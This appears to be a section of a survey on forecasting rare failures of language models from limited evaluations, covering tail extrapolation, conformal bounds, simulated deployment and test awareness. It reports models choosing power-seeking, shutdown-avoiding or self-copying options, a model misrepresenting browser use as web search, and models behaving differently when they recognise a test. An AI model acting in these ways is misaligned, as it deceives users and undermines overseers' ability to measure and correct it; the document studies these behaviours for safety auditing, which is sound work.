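1. Estimate the per-prompt rate, p, for each of m evaluation prompts.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A rate of 1 in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37. Scores have no upper limit, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a rate below 100%.
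3. Keep the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability, S, of each, meaning the share of all prompts that score at least as high. For the k-th highest score, this is about k/m.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst-query risk for n prompts, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a rate.

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 prompts gives a rate of 1 in a million at the top 1% of prompts and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a factor of 1.5. On a straight line it falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

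| Prompts in deployment | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.22% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The same line gives the behaviour frequency. It reaches a rate of 1% at S = 1/51,000, so about one prompt in 51,000 should have a rate above 1%. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing random rates, taking the top 1/m from the line and the rest from the evaluation. In the example, the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 12%. An ordinary evaluation with one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would have well under a 1% chance of showing a failure.

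### What extreme value theory supports

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem is that if the suitably rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that distribution belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull family. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which they expect a straight line in the tail. They base this choice on an analogy with training, where a model's loss falls predictably with more computation. Searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern.

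That analogy is not a proof, and even the right family would not guarantee a straight line over a long range. The maximum of normally distributed scores also tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of the scores themselves curves. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises a normal score by 0.76 standard deviations, and the next two tenfold steps raise it by only 0.63 and 0.55. A straight line would add 0.76 each time and so forecast too high a risk.

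*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the tail using a more general formula with a shape parameter, ξ, that is zero for a straight line, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 1.7% if ξ is 0, 8.8% if it is 0.2 and 0.4% if it is −0.2. Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases, because an estimate of ξ from ten points has a standard error of about 0.3.

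### Forecasts for dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues started with 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. In most experiments, the per-prompt rate was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the key fact. Finding this probability takes a single calculation instead of thousands of sampled answers.

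Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to assuming that −ln p is log-normal, rather than fitting a line to the top ten.

| Worst-query forecasts | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
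| Forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

A mean log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involve very small probabilities, since a model rarely writes one exact sentence and the average absolute errors were below 2 percentage points.

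The line did better on behaviour frequency, where the rate was the probability of a single keyword. Its typical error was a factor of 6 to 7, while the baseline's was in the thousands. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 evaluation prompts, the mean log error was 1.3 for the line and 2.5 for the baseline.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to a real audit. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for reusing the highest rate in the evaluation. When the highest rate was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in the simulated deployment, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases. This method needs at least ten prompts with failures, because an estimated rate of zero has no finite score.

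### Power-seeking and red-teaming

The method also works when nobody is trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular purpose, such as medical or sales advice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The per-prompt rate was the probability that it chose the misaligned option.

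The mean log error for worst-query risk was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Some of these forecasts were easy, because a forecast and a true rate that are both above 50% cannot differ by more than a factor of two. When no system prompt in the evaluation made the misaligned option the more likely one, the error rose to 0.19 and the baseline's to 0.28. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model does in open-ended tasks.

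Another experiment used the forecasts to choose which model should write attack prompts. For the same money, a red team could buy either many prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku or a tenth to a hundredth as many from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forecasts correctly predicted which model would find the riskier prompt in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two models' worst prompts differed in risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The forecasts tended to be too high, especially over longer ranges, which is the error a curved tail would cause.

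### Why the forecast is not a confidence bound

The worst-query forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so using them as upper bounds gave only 66% confidence. They are best guesses without uncertainty estimates, which Jones and colleagues leave to future work.

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, ten scores determine its slope only to within about 30%. In the example, an error of that size could put the forecast for 100,000 prompts anywhere between 0.5% and 4%. A confidence interval that accounts for this error would be valid only if the tail is in fact straight.

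An auditor could instead add a safety margin based on how far earlier forecasts fell short. For a 95% bound, this takes at least 19 comparable cases, and with exactly 19 the margin must equal the worst shortfall. Jones and colleagues tested exactly 19 questions. But a margin based on those questions would give a valid bound for a new harm only if the new case were like a random draw from the same collection. Because some forecasts missed by several powers of ten, the bound might also be too high to be useful.

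Little is certain without such assumptions. If 1,000 evaluation prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts come from the same distribution and no two have the same rate, there is a 98.9% chance that the riskiest prompt is in the deployment. The evaluation data alone don't limit how far its rate exceeds the highest rate in the evaluation. The auditor can still bound the share of high-rate prompts by treating each prompt as one trial. If all 1,000 evaluation prompts have rates below 1%, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of prompts in the distribution have rates of 1% or more. The straight-line forecast of one in 51,000 is about 150 times lower than this bound, and the difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the tail.

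*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make forecasts of an agent's worst case more accurate by training the agent itself. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part for fitting the forecast and a large part that simulates deployment.

### Forecasts for new wordings

Angell and colleagues make a shorter extrapolation that needs no assumption about the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of evaluation prompts with a failure rate of at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

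1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 1% of evaluation prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The per-prompt rates come from importance sampling and cover any harmful answer, not just one fixed sentence.

To test the formula, they pooled their Grok-3 paraphrases, used a random 30% as the evaluation, and forecast the risk for the other 70%. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because, with 25 paraphrases per request, almost every request in the simulated deployment also had a paraphrase in the evaluation. The experiment shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but it does not test new requests. The formula also gives zero risk for any threshold above the highest rate in the evaluation, however large the deployment.

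### A lower bound on the first failure

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies how many times a model can answer a given prompt before its first failure. If a prompt has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the model will give at least 105 clean answers before it fails. The paper's method predicts a lower bound like this for each new prompt from its text alone.

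The auditor first trains a regression model to predict when failures occur, then corrects its predictions on separate calibration prompts. The auditor selects each calibration prompt with a known probability and samples answers until a failure appears or the number of answers reaches a planned limit. Prompts that were less likely to be selected get more weight. The auditor then uses the highest lower bounds for which the weighted share of prompts that fail before their bound is at most 10%.

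Unlike the straight-line forecast, this bound is proven. It holds for about 90% of new prompts, for any model and any prompt distribution, even if repeated answers to the same prompt depend on one another. The guarantee includes an allowance for calibration error, and this allowance grows with the largest weight. With 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence in the calibration, the allowance is about 3 percentage points if the auditor tests every prompt. If some prompts have only a one-in-ten chance of selection, the guaranteed share falls from 90% to about 72%.

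In practice the coverage was close to 90%. Davidov and colleagues used nearly 100,000 half-sentences from a dataset designed to measure toxicity, and sampled about 30 million completions from Llama 3.2 1B. They labelled the completions with an automated classifier and treated its labels as correct.

The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts, so the bounds could fail on all of the riskiest 10%. Davidov and colleagues warn against selecting prompts with especially high or low bounds and assuming that the 90% still holds for them. For rare failures, the guarantee can be almost uninformative. If a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, a prediction of a million clean answers to every prompt would be correct for 99.9% of prompts. The method is more useful for deciding which prompts need extra checks than for bounding the worst-query risk.

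### A developer's predictions against real traffic

All these methods assume that the evaluation and the deployment draw prompts from the same distribution. The experiments of Jones and colleagues met this assumption by design, since both sets came from the same pool of generated prompts. Real users ask different things, and attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the failure rates OpenAI predicted for its models with the rates it observed after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next answer. The predicted rate was the share of these answers that were failures. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, 20 kinds of misbehaviour and four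 releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze the predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated their software after the release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 predictions, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so even a crude method could achieve a high correlation.

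For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation had no significant advantage over assuming that each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories: 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and 3 of the other 9. The comparison in the first group favours the simulation, because these are by definition the categories that the previous rate predicted badly. The simulation did better against predictions based on OpenAI's usual test prompts, which were chosen because they had caused failures before, and was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories.

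The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. Most of the large errors persisted, so differences between the simulated and real software mainly caused them. The change in prompts alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold. This smaller error is encouraging for updates to an existing product, but Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a model gains major new abilities or tools.

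Outside auditors don't have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate. WildChat contains few examples of agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, and errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to them. A few very large errors probably account for most of that difference.

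### Models that recognise a test

Even perfectly representative prompts can mislead the auditor if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the prompts it classifies as real use and on none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of an auditor's prompts as tests, it has a 37% chance of giving 10,000 clean answers in a row. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 0.03%, about thirty times lower than the rate among real users. A forecast extrapolated from the evaluation would have the same error.

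Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated deployments. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but OpenAI reports elsewhere that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

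Replaying real conversations therefore reduces the difference in prompts and makes the model less likely to identify the conversation as a test, but it finds only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. At the mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 12,500 times a day.
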